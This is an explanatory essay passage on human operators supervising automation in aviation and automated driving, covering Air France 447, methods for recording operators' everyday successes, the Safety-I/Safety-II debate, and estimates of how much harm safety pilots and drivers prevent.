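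Operators can also lose situation awareness, their understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a route-planning task with different amounts of computer help, then took the help away. People who had relied on full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to make decisions, though they had still registered the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people process information less thoroughly when they watch a decision being made instead of making it themselves.

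Reviewers in the PARC/CAST working group found a similar pattern in accident reports. They judged that pilots were out of the control loop, and so unprepared to take over, in 54% of the 26 accidents, and overconfident in the automation in about 27%. The reviewers based these judgements on what investigators wrote after the event, and hindsight may inflate the percentages.

The evidence on declining manual flying skill is more mixed. The group identified manual handling errors in over 60% of the accidents, and nearly every organisation it interviewed mentioned a possible decline. But few had direct evidence, because airlines don't usually collect data on it. The group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, which found significant differences in control inputs between pilots of more and less automated aircraft, especially in abnormal situations.

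A later experiment suggests that pilots' thinking skills may be a bigger problem than their manual control. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly intact. They more often had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If that holds more widely, extra hand flying on clear days would help pilots carry out a response but do little to help them diagnose the fault, which is often harder.

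### Air France 447

About five months before the Jetstar flight, Air France flight 447 had the same kind of fault. It was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. The airspeed readings became temporarily inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

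The aircraft alerted the pilots that the autopilot had disconnected, so they didn't have to detect this themselves. But they had no advance warning, and therefore no time to look over the instruments and understand the situation before they had to fly. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, and neither had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. The pilot at the controls made excessive inputs. The French accident investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) attributes these partly to "the startle effect and the emotional shock" of the disconnection (quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*).

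Less than a minute after the disconnection, before the captain returned, these inputs had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly normally. It stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots didn't recognise the stall or recover from it. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from cruise to impact with the Atlantic in under four and a half minutes. All 228 people on board died.

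In four and a half minutes, the pilots faced two problems with separate deadlines. For the first minute or so, they temporarily lost their airspeed readings, which they could have handled by keeping pitch and thrust steady. Their own inputs then stalled the aircraft, and they could recover only by lowering the nose. They had to notice, diagnose, choose and act again, with less time and while still confused about the first fault. A safety analysis that covers only the original fault and whether the crew fixes it would miss this path to an accident.

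The Jetstar flight is an imperfect comparison because its airspeed problem was brief and its captain was in his seat. Still, a safe outcome from this fault seems to have depended partly on circumstances no one had specified, such as who happened to be in the cockpit.

### How much better design can help

Some researchers object that studies like these blame human nature for the effects of bad equipment. Neogi and colleagues distinguish limits of human thinking that would appear in any design from poor performance caused by particular tools, tasks or surroundings, which a designer can change.

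Several of the findings above support the objection. Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers detected far more failures when monitoring was their only task. In the driving studies, drivers took over faster when the car alerted them by sound or vibration than when it used only a visual signal or none. They took over more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. The PARC/CAST working group found that automation had behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way in about 46% of the accidents and 60% of the major incidents.

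Air France 447 also involved a design problem. The A330's stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the aircraft's computers then treated the sensor readings it relied on as invalid. During the descent, lowering the nose, which was the correct response, could therefore raise the measured speed and restart the warning, while pulling back could stop it again. More practice would have helped these pilots, but so would a warning that didn't start when they responded correctly.

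There is also evidence that redesign has limits. A US regulator's 1996 report found that pilots often lost track of their autopilot's mode, partly because the displays made mode changes easy to miss. Manufacturers changed some displays so that pilots would look at the actual mode, and some airlines required crews to call out every change. Other airlines found the callouts burdensome and distracting. By 2013, the PARC/CAST group considered these measures only partly successful. Some airlines told the group they had emphasised modes so much that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

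Even crews who followed the procedures for checking modes sometimes became confused. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what each mode would do and drew on more knowledge and more thorough briefings than the procedures required. A display can support this implicit safety contribution but doesn't replace it.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, goes further, arguing that the field tends to treat variability in what people do as a liability, even though few of its own solutions would work without it. The anticipating crews and the first officer who didn't wait ten seconds to put out an engine fire are good examples of useful variability. But variability also includes the harmful inputs on Air France 447. To preserve the useful kind, designers need to know which departures from the expected response make things safer, and in which situations.

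Design can also lengthen the time available. If the car in the earlier example had warned its driver 300 metres before the lorry, instead of leaving the driver to spot it at 180 metres, the driver would have had 7.5 seconds to start braking instead of 3.5. Someone who needed 4.5 seconds would have stopped comfortably. But the car can only warn of dangers it detects. When its sensors miss the lorry, as they did in the example, the driver has to notice it unaided.

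## Why operators' successes go unrecorded, and how to record them

When a crew catches a problem early and lands on time, nothing prompts an investigation. Airlines and regulators therefore know far more about how operators fail than about how they succeed, and designers who rely on their data see an unrepresentative set of flights. Researchers have several ways to record successes, but none captures both what operators did and why on a large number of ordinary flights.

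### Judging from the wrong flights

Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one that the statistician Abraham Wald worked on during the Second World War. The Allies could armour only a few areas of their aircraft because armour is heavy. Analysts mapped the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned. Wald advised armouring the areas without holes, rather than the obvious choice of those with the most, because aircraft hit in the areas without holes had not made it home.

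Suppose enemy fire hits 100 aircraft in the engines and 100 others in the fuselage. The engine hits bring down 60 aircraft and the fuselage hits five. Anyone who inspects only the survivors will find 40 with damaged engines and 95 with damaged fuselages, and may decide to armour the fuselage, even though engine hits are 12 times as deadly.

Civil aviation has the opposite gap in its data, because investigators study the aircraft that were lost and seldom look closely at those that landed safely. They therefore can't easily tell whether something they find in accidents is also common on safe flights. For example, the statistic that up to 80% of accidents involve human error doesn't show how often crews make similar errors and land safely.

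Stewart, Matthews and others, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, studied more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, where published arrival procedures tell crews what route to follow and how high to be at points along it. Only 12.4% of the flights fully complied, meaning that they stayed within 300 feet of the altitude restrictions and within a mile of the route's centreline. Because nearly nine in ten ordinary arrivals strayed from the procedure, an investigator who learned that a crashed aircraft had done so might overrate its importance without this comparison.

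The flight tracks don't show that nearly nine in ten crews were adapting skilfully either, because they don't record the crews' reasons. A crew may have avoided a storm, obeyed a controller or entered the wrong altitude in the flight computer. The measure is also all-or-nothing, so missing one restriction by 400 feet counts the same as abandoning the route. To call a departure from the profile a safety contribution, an analyst would need to know why the crew made it and what would probably have happened otherwise.

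### Why nobody writes successes down

Most aviation reports begin with something going wrong. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. Its analysts have 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the main problem and 16 for contributing problems. They have only four for air traffic control's response: issuing an advisory or alert, issuing a new clearance, providing assistance and separating traffic. When NASA asked controllers what else belonged on that list, they suggested 16 more actions, such as correcting a pilot who had repeated an instruction wrongly or cancelling a takeoff clearance.

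Operators also see much of this work as too ordinary to report. Controllers told NASA that adapting to routine disturbances was "what they get paid to do". The FAA has a channel for reporting work that goes "above and beyond", but the controllers thought colleagues might be reluctant to use it for anything less than, say, talking a novice pilot down through cloud. Holbrook, Stephens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning About Routine Successful Pilot Techniques Using a Cued Retrospective Think-Aloud Task* that even people who are willing to describe their successes may leave out details, consider them unimportant or fail to recall them.

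Flight recorders avoid these problems because they run whether or not anyone thinks the flight is interesting. But a recording may show that a pilot reduced speed without showing that the pilot had just heard that the aircraft ahead was slowing down. Similarly, records from a chemical plant can show that an operator opened a valve early, but not what the operator was worried about.

Matching recordings with operators' own reports would help, but privacy protections make this difficult. Much of the data in the FAA's sharing system no longer includes the airline or the time of the flight, which analysts need to reliably connect a report to a recording. Removing the protections could make things worse, since early flight-data programmes succeeded only after clear agreements that airlines wouldn't use the data to discipline individuals, according to a US government review cited in *Advancing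 Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025).

A prevented event may leave no trace. Even a recovery from a serious fault can fail to prevent the next accident. The crew of the flight before the 2018 Lion Air crash recovered from the same fault on the same aircraft. A pilot who slows down early and never gets too close to the aircraft ahead has even less to report. Nobody can count these non-events directly, although researchers have tried to estimate how many accidents operators prevent.

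### NASA's 2019 study

Holbrook and colleagues looked for these missing successes in interviews and in data that airlines already had. They interviewed 21 pilots from a major airline between flights at a US airport. Each pilot described a specific unplanned or unexpected event from routine flying. The researchers asked about real events because people discussing a hypothetical problem tend to describe how the work is supposed to go.

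They also interviewed 12 tower controllers, who had 33 years' experience on average. Ten of the 12 estimated that they showed resilient performance at least once in every session at their position, and a controller works several sessions per shift. Nine said they made traffic decisions that no policy or procedure explicitly specified at least once a week, and seven of those said they did so at least daily. But the controllers had just seen a presentation on resilience, which may have encouraged them to see it in their own work.

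The team identified 17 strategies from the interviews and grouped them under Hollnagel's four capacities. Pilots anticipated when a published arrival wouldn't work and compared the time they had with the time they would need. They monitored their own workload and limits as well as the traffic. Their responses included shortening or dropping tasks when time was tight, and sometimes delaying a decision because acting without a key piece of information could make things worse. They also drew on what they had learned, for instance by running through a procedure in their heads before trying it. The team didn't ask the pilots how often they used these strategies, so the list shows only their variety.

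The researchers then looked for two of the strategies in flight recordings. The first was acting early to avoid running out of room or time. They chose a known problem, being too fast at 1,000 feet on the way in to land, and took 500 flights on which this had happened and 500 on which it hadn't. The search went as follows:

1. The team selected 60 of the 300 variables recorded on each flight, such as airspeed, pitch and rate of descent.
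2. A machine-learning program learned which patterns tended to come before an excessive speed at 1,000 feet.
3. The program then gave each moment of a flight a score for how likely the problem had become.
4. The team looked at flights that ended normally for places where the score rose and then fell, since the pilot might have done something there to correct the situation.

On one such flight, the speed selected on the pilot's display was higher than usual for that point in the descent. When the pilot selected a lower speed, the nose rose slightly, the aircraft slowed and the score dropped sharply. On another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed. The pilot reduced the rate of descent and the speed stopped rising. The speed was still high, but the aircraft didn't exceed the limit at 1,000 feet.

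These two flights show that early corrections can be visible in data airlines already collect, but they don't show how common such corrections are. A falling score is only a prediction that the danger has passed, and a change in the wind might sometimes lower it without any help from the pilot.

The second search was for signs that pilots choose good moments for their tasks. Before takeoff, a pilot must move the rudder, ailerons and elevators through their full range to check that they work, but can decide when. The team located this check on 980 departures from Barcelona. Pilots did it at one right-angled turn, onto the taxiway beside the runway, on 478 flights (48.8%). The five most common places, all at right-angled turns, accounted for 67.7%, and nobody did the check before starting to taxi.

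Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the pilots' favourite place to turn is a good one because pilots there can probably see the runway and the queue, and no longer have to work out their route. That is plausible, but the turns could also cluster there because pilots picked up the habit from one another, without anyone weighing up the workload. The researchers recommend interviewing pilots who use the airport.

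The study's main finding was that interviews and recordings provide different information, and that existing approaches to safety data aren't designed to combine them. It also found that much of what operators do relies on experience that no system collects. Its eight recommendations to NASA included defining safety by the presence of desired behaviour as well as the absence of undesired behaviour, and developing reporting methods that prompt people to describe what they did well.

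### What each method captures and misses

Samu and Kiernan compare the main sources of data on everyday airline work. The table combines their assessment with NASA's experience of other methods.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line observation audits | How crews handle threats and errors on ordinary flights | Many precautions taken before a threat appears | A trained observer on every flight |
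| Day-to-day controller surveys | Good habits in five areas of a controller's work | Anything outside those areas | A trained observer at every session |
| Voluntary reports | The reporter's own account of an event, often with reasons | Uneventful work and anything people choose not to report | Cheap to collect, slow to read |
| Pilot surveys | Disruptions and responses that pilots remember | Habits pilots aren't aware of, and pilots who don't reply | Low |
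| Simulator video with pilots' commentary | Thoughts and small actions, minute by minute | How the same crew behaves on a real flight | Very high per crew |
| Flight data | Exact timing and size of control movements | Reasons, and actions that move no control | High to set up, then low per flight |

The PARC/CAST working group took its figures on how often airline crews deal with malfunctions from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA). Samu and Kiernan credit the audits with capturing resilient practices. Holbrook and colleagues are more critical, because observers have codes for what goes wrong but record what the crew did well only in free text, which is hard to analyse. Crews may also behave differently when someone is watching.

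Air traffic services in Britain and Ireland designed their Day-to-Day Safety Survey from the start to record good practice. Observers look at five areas: how controllers scan, listen, keep written records while they speak, manage their flight strips (the records of each flight) and practise "defensive controlling" (leaving extra room for mistakes). The survey catches some precautions that LOSA can miss, but it records a useful habit only if the habit fits one of these areas.

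#### Surveys

NASA has tried surveys as a cheaper alternative. Billman, Hobbs and colleagues, in *The contribution of pilots to resilience in normal operations*, asked Boeing 737 pilots 49 questions about the descent and landing on their most recent flight. Responses came from 25 paid volunteers (a 96% response rate) and 65 unpaid check captains, senior pilots who assess others (about 22%). Pilots reported that about 21% of the flights were not "textbook", meaning they had to think beyond the standard procedures. On one flight the runway was changed late, and on another the pilots were told to speed up and descend faster after they had already set up the aircraft to land.

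The check captains who replied may have had more interesting flights than those who didn't. Billman and colleagues add that pilots may give answers that make them look good, repeat ideas from their training or misremember the flight. The researchers conclude that surveys may work better for starting discussions than for measuring resilience.

#### Mining reports

Language models make it practical to read large numbers of voluntary reports. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Matthews (2025) used a small model to search 254,126 ASRS narratives written between 1988 and 2024 for examples of the four capacities. It extracted 146,517 examples of responding, 101,816 of learning and 48,359 of monitoring, but only 244 of anticipating.

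The shortage of anticipation makes sense if people report mainly when it has failed or come too late. But the model may also have been bad at recognising it. Matthews reports no comparison with human coders, and some of the results are clearly wrong. For example, the model's themes for resilient responses in runway incidents included failing to follow air traffic control's instructions. A better model might make fewer such mistakes, but it still couldn't recover successes that nobody reported, and someone would still have to check a sample of its results by hand.

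In *Assessing Resilience and Human Variability Within Aviation Safety*, Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, studied 1,700 reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. They compared what people reported doing with what FAA guidance told them to do. They concluded that variation in what people do helps to cause most incursions and also to resolve most of them. They add that the second effect is "often taken for granted". They don't report how many incursion reports support each half of this conclusion.

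#### Asking pilots to narrate a recording

The most detailed records come from simulators. *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* (Fettrow, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set of 24 airline pilots, in 12 crews, flying arrivals into Charlotte, North Carolina. The crews faced problems based on real reports. On one arrival the autopilot failed to make a turn, and on another the controller gave the crew the wrong altitude. Cameras, eye trackers and sensors for brain and heart activity recorded the pilots.

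The next day, each pilot wrote an event report on one of the flights, watched a replay and rewrote the report. Comparing the two drafts should show what a pilot leaves out when writing from memory. The crew then watched another of their flights, and the researchers paused the video every minute so that both pilots could explain what they had been doing and thinking.

*Understanding Pilot Resilient Performance in Weather Risk Management* (Holbrook, 2024) describes how one crew avoided thunderstorms. Two analysts divided the pilots' commentary into 100 statements. They judged that 33 described thinking an observer couldn't readily have seen, and 20 described positive actions that formal training didn't directly cover. These figures could be very different for another crew. In one example, the first officer rested an arm on the thrust levers to feel whether the automation was moving them. A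 flight recorder would capture the levers' movement but not the arm. A designer who didn't know about this habit could remove the cue, and on many Airbus aircraft the levers do stay still when the automatic system changes the thrust.

Collecting this much detail required a full-motion simulator, a live controller and most of two days for each crew. Software could reduce the work of analysing the recordings, but the automatic transcription that Fettrow and colleagues tried got some of the radio language wrong, and they planned to have experts correct it. A team from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and NASA is now using speech recognition and language analysis on simulator recordings. According to Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, an opinion article by the university's president, the team is also developing a language model to search accident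 reports for things the crews did well.

### Learning from all operations

In July 2021 the Flight Safety Foundation called for data collection to expand beyond hazardous events to routine operations, as Informa Markets (2021) reported. The foundation named this approach "learning from all operations". Several companies, including American Airlines, Southwest, Japan Airlines and Cathay Pacific, have started such programmes, either before the call or since.

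American Airlines' Learning and Improvement Team, which began in 2020, puts trained pilots in the cockpit's spare seat to record how crews learn, plan, adapt and coordinate. These observers code specific actions, such as sharing out tasks to even the workload. By February 2021 the team had observed 96 flights and was also interviewing pilots, according to the airline's *Learning and Improvement Team (LIT)* (2021). The team says that training and a refined list of codes have made its observers more consistent. If two observers disagree about what counts as adapting, recorded differences between flights may only reflect who was observing.

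The samples are still tiny compared with the roughly 45,000 flights in US airspace every day. Matthews notes that American can observe only a limited number of flights each year and that some airlines can't afford such a programme. A sensible compromise would be for airlines to search flight data for unusual patterns and interview the pilots involved while they still remember the flight, provided this can be done without making them feel accused.

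### Safety-I and Safety-II

Most of these programmes draw on Hollnagel's distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II. In Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong, and analysts look for the causes of accidents to remove or control them. In Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right, and analysts study how people achieve this as conditions change.

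Hollnagel argues that things go right partly because people keep adjusting their work to the situation. Procedures describe "work-as-imagined", which always differs somewhat from "work-as-done". The adjustments occasionally fail, but they help far more often, and a manager who tried to eliminate them would lose that help too.

Recording successes also has a practical benefit, because ordinary flights give analysts much more to measure than accidents do. In a system with about one fatal accident in ten million operations, a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in the accident figures, according to an estimate that Holbrook and colleagues cite. Many other things will have changed by then.

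Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the distinction in *Safety III* (2020). She argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to the work of safety engineers, who for decades have analysed hazards before a system enters service and designed it to control them, as well as investigating accidents. She proposed treating safety as a property of the whole system, including the design that people have to work with.

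Holbrook and colleagues accept that risk assessment looks ahead to possible abnormal events, but object that it doesn't systematically examine what happens every day. They also present Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. Leveson seems right that the name Safety-I lumps together very different practices, some of them far from reactive. But the four ASRS categories for controllers' actions show that the gap in the data exists regardless of the name.

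Critics, including the psychologist Dominic Cooper in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2022), have also asked for evidence that Safety-II works. Even supporters partly concede the point. Coville and colleagues report that MITRE's literature review found many theoretical views but few practical applications with an immediate positive effect. Supporters have offered little evidence in reply so far. According to Aviation Week, the directors of American's and Southwest's programmes say they have seen results, but the article gives no figures. Accidents are rare, which makes Safety-II attractive but also makes it hard to prove that any programme has prevented one.

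Samu and Kiernan respond to some sceptics' worry that studying success breeds complacency by saying that the aim is to collect all the data, good and bad. That deals with the risk of ignoring failures, but not with the risk of mistaking a lucky shortcut for a good practice. Coville and colleagues suggest that the FAA could identify and promote behaviour that breaks the rules but makes flying safer. Doing so would need much stronger evidence than a run of good outcomes. If crews have used a shortcut 10,000 times without an accident, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. Holbrook and colleagues put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial jet flight at 2 in 10 million, which is 1,500 times lower.

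Operators' skill can also hide problems that need fixing. Billman and colleagues warn that human adaptability can let bad designs and procedures persist, and Holbrook and colleagues note that constantly making up for design flaws adds to operators' workload. For example, one of the Charlotte arrivals in the simulator study is known to be awkward for the Boeing 737-800, because crews have to lose so much height and speed that they need extra drag. An airline that recorded how its best crews manage this could teach the technique to the others, but it should also ask the FAA whether the arrival could be redesigned.

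## Estimating how much harm operators prevent

Two common claims about airline safety seem to conflict. One is that human error contributes to up to 80% of accidents. The other is that pilots "produce safety far more often than they reduce it", as NASA's Immanuel Barshi put it in *Why Didn’t They Just Follow the Procedure?* (2025).

The 80% figure comes from accident investigations. Holbrook (2021), in the *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*, cites Wiegmann and Shappell (2003), who gave a range of 70% to 80%. Kramer, Etherington and colleagues report in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* that accident statistics list the flight crew as a causal factor in over 60% of fatal accidents to large transport aircraft. People who want more automation often read such figures as the share of accidents that removing people would prevent. In 2016 Uber, which was planning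 an air taxi service, identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it then argued that companies seeking the safest possible operation would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible".

Barshi and Holbrook object that this reasoning ignores the flights that ended safely. Holbrook estimates that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident that pilot error contributes to.

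Both claims can be true. The 80% figure is a share of the accidents that happened, so it can't measure how many accidents people prevent.

### Holbrook's table

Holbrook presented the calculation as "a thought experiment" in the slides *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). It uses worldwide figures for commercial jets from 2007 to 2016, when there were 244 million departures and 388 accidents in which the aircraft was lost or at least one person died.

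1. If human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, people account for 310 of them and other causes for 78.
2. The other 243,999,612 flights ended without an accident.
3. If crews managed a malfunction on 20% of those, as observers found on ordinary flights, they intervened on 48,799,922 safe flights.
4. Dividing 48,799,922 by 310 gives about 157,400.

| | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
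| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

The table gives good reason to study safe flights, which was Holbrook's main purpose. It is a much weaker measure of how much safety pilots add, because the ratio compares 48.8 million flights on which a crew did something useful, however minor, with only the 310 errors that ended in an accident. A crew that deals with a faulty cabin temperature sensor therefore counts as much as one that lands without engines, and a crew that enters the wrong altitude without causing an accident doesn't count against pilots at all.

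The ratio also depends heavily on definitions. Barshi argues that human limitations are behind every accident and human capabilities behind every safe flight. He therefore divides all 243,999,612 safe flights by all 388 accidents and gets 628,865 to 1, which he considers closer to operational reality. This is four times Holbrook's ratio, but it uses no new data about what pilots do. BALPA, the British pilots' union, argues more modestly that the 157,000 figure covers only malfunctions, so the real rate of successful intervention is probably far higher. That is likely true if the aim is to count interventions, but a broader count would also include many more precautions that turned out not to matter.

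### How many of the interventions averted an accident?

A fairer test compares accidents prevented with accidents caused. Pilots' interventions prevented more accidents than people caused only if more than 310 of the 48.8 million interventions, about 1 in 157,000, averted an accident.

| Share of interventions that averted an accident | Accidents averted | Compared with the 310 that people contributed to |
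|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4,880 | Nearly 16 times as many |
| 1 in 157,000 | About 310 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 49 | Less than a sixth as many |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Kramer and colleagues write that "little or no quantitative data exists" on how many accidents crews avert. To find out, researchers would need to know how often each kind of malfunction occurs and how often it would cause an accident if the crew did not intervene.

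The second of these is especially hard to estimate from ordinary flights, because a few serious malfunctions could account for nearly all the benefit. Suppose that 999 malfunctions in 1,000 are harmless and the other one has a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident unless the crew deals with it. On average, 1 intervention in 10,000 then averts an accident. If only 1 malfunction in 100,000 is serious, the average falls to 1 in 1,000,000. The observers behind the 20% figure saw only about 1,800 flights with a malfunction. On average, they would see about two serious malfunctions in the first case, and they would almost certainly see none in the second, so they could barely distinguish the two cases from their data.

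The answer also depends on what "without the intervention" means. If it means having no pilots at all, then pilots save every flight, because no current airliner could complete a normal flight without them. Holbrook's count implies a narrower comparison, with a crew that flies normally but ignores the malfunction. A company that wants to replace the pilots needs to compare them with whatever would replace them.

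### A general estimate

The same reasoning applies to drivers and plant operators. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

harm prevented = interventions × chance of harm without them − harm the interventions caused

An estimate of the harm operators prevent must subtract both the harm that occurs despite their interventions and the harm those interventions cause. Suppose safety drivers take over from automated cars 1,000 times, and 2% of those situations, or 20, would otherwise have ended in a collision. If four of those collisions happen anyway, and the drivers cause three new ones by braking in front of someone, they have prevented 13 overall. Where collisions vary in severity, an analyst can do this calculation separately for minor and serious ones.

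The number of interventions is usually the easiest part to measure, but it still takes some care. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that a driver's first input shows only that an intervention has begun. Judging whether it was enough requires looking at the car's motion afterwards.

The chance of harm if the operator had not intervened is a counterfactual estimate, and one way to get it is by experiment. Kramer and colleagues tested 18 airline crews in a Boeing 737-800 simulator and varied how many pilots were available when something failed. In a hydraulic leak, six crews had both pilots in the cockpit, six had one pilot who could call back a resting colleague, and six runs had a single pilot throughout.

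Two pilots took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist, and the other groups took about three times as long. A lone pilot meant to hold altitude but chose the wrong autopilot mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. Another worked through the checklist for almost ten minutes before re-engaging an autopilot, and the aircraft descended 12,000 feet in that time. All 18 runs still ended in a safe landing.

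These results show that a second pilot makes this failure easier to manage, but they provide little evidence about accidents. Even if lone pilots crashed in 39% of such flights, six safe landings in a row would happen about one time in 20. Every run had at least one pilot, so the experiment can't measure how much pilots contribute in total, only what the second one adds.

### Simulating what the car would have done

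When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, engineers can rerun the driving software from the same moment to see what it would have done. This gives companies testing automated cars an advantage over airlines in estimating how much harm operators prevent.

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, described how Waymo did this for its cars around Phoenix, Arizona. In 2019 those cars drove 6.1 million miles with a trained operator in the driver's seat. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo analysed the event in up to four steps:

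1. Engineers gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds.
2. They checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
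4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over to keep up speed. In the recording, the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows but the car behind moves as it did in the recording, they collide, although the real driver would probably have braked.

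In simulation, 27 takeovers led to contact and more than 99.9% did not, which implies more than 27,000 takeovers in total. Only a tiny fraction of them had anything to do with safety. By this estimate, operators prevented one contact about every 226,000 miles. They also made two actual collisions less severe. Counting every takeover as a prevented collision would have overstated the operators' effect more than a thousandfold.

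Waymo counted 29 simulated contacts (the 27 prevented collisions and the two milder ones) and 18 actual ones. The simulated contacts included five severe enough to set off an airbag, and Waymo expected none of them to cause life-threatening injuries.

#### Choices that drive the answer

These results depend partly on which software version was simulated. Waymo simulated each event with the software that had been running at the time, which is the right version for estimating what operators contributed in 2019. A later version might have had fewer collisions, but partly because engineers had used these same events to improve it. To estimate what operators would add to a newer car, engineers would need events that hadn't been used to improve its software.

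Assumptions about other people can matter even more. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If Waymo had assumed that the driver would swerve in time, there would have been no simulated collision for the operator to prevent. Waymo also used a single predicted response for each situation, although real people's reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive.

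More recent work shows how much these assumptions can change a result. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) simulated a car following another that suddenly brakes. With the standard settings for the following driver, the model kept very large gaps and produced no collisions, so the simulation needed a realistic mix of timid and aggressive drivers. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), a model that drew driving behaviour from a normal distribution produced significantly too few crashes, while one that allowed for more extreme behaviour roughly matched the real rate. An analyst who used the standard settings or the normal distribution would conclude that safety drivers were hardly needed.

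The simulation can also suggest that a takeover was a mistake. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a test platform that keeps the driving software running in a virtual copy of the road after the operator takes over. In one test, the car was turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle, and the operator slowed to let it pass. In the simulation, the software turned first and braked less, and the researchers called the takeover inappropriate. But the software's turn worked because the simulated oncoming vehicle slowed to give way. The operator couldn't count on a real driver doing that, so yielding may well have been sensible.

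#### Predictions that inherit the operator's success

Some researchers now use driving world models, AI systems that generate video of how a traffic scene will develop if the car takes a given action. These could make counterfactual estimates much easier, but *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that the usual training recordings contain almost no collisions, partly because drivers and safety operators resolved most conflicts before a collision occurred. The researchers gave two leading models, Vista and GEM, dashcam footage from just before real accidents, and the models often predicted that nothing bad would happen.

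An analyst who used such a model to judge takeovers would tend to find that the car would have been safe without them. The better safety operators had been at preventing collisions in the training data, the less useful they would seem. The researchers trained their own model on a roughly even mix of routine driving and accident videos, and it predicted collisions more accurately while keeping its false-positive rate low.

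Even a more realistic model might not show what would have happened without the operator's intervention. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what could happen after a given action and working out what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose a safety driver brakes, and two seconds later a car pulls out of a side street. A world model given only the video from before the braking has no information about that car, so it may generate a plausible future with an empty road, which makes the braking look pointless.

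To estimate a true counterfactual, analysts must infer the situation from the whole recording, including the part after the takeover, then change only the car's action and predict the result. Waymo's method partly did this by keeping other road users' recorded movements unless they overlapped with the simulated car.

Real driving can't confirm any of these predictions, because each event happens only once. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two world models in a simulator that could replay the same scene with a different action, and neither model's predictions matched the result. The predictions improved substantially when the models were given evidence from the rest of the recording. The tests covered only about the first second after the change, before other drivers would have had much time to react.

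Experimenters can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what will happen if nobody intervenes. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants sat in a driving simulator while the automation silently failed to detect a motorcyclist. The car was set to hit the motorcyclist unless the participant intervened, so every successful intervention certainly prevented a collision. Such an experiment can't show how often real automation fails like this.

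### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers usually approach the question from the other direction, by estimating how likely operators are to fail at a task they must perform after a fault. Regulators use such estimates when deciding how far a plant may rely on its operators. Three of the main methods are:

- THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in full in 1983. Analysts split a task into small steps, look up an error probability for each, adjust it for conditions such as stress, and add the chances of someone catching the error.
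- SPAR-H, a quicker method from 2005. It starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action, and multiplies these by factors for eight conditions, including training, stress and the time available.
- IDHEAS, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator. It separates running out of time from failing to detect, understand, decide, act or coordinate. If the probability of running out of time is Pt and that of the other failures is Pc, the total is 1 − (1 − Pt) × (1 − Pc).

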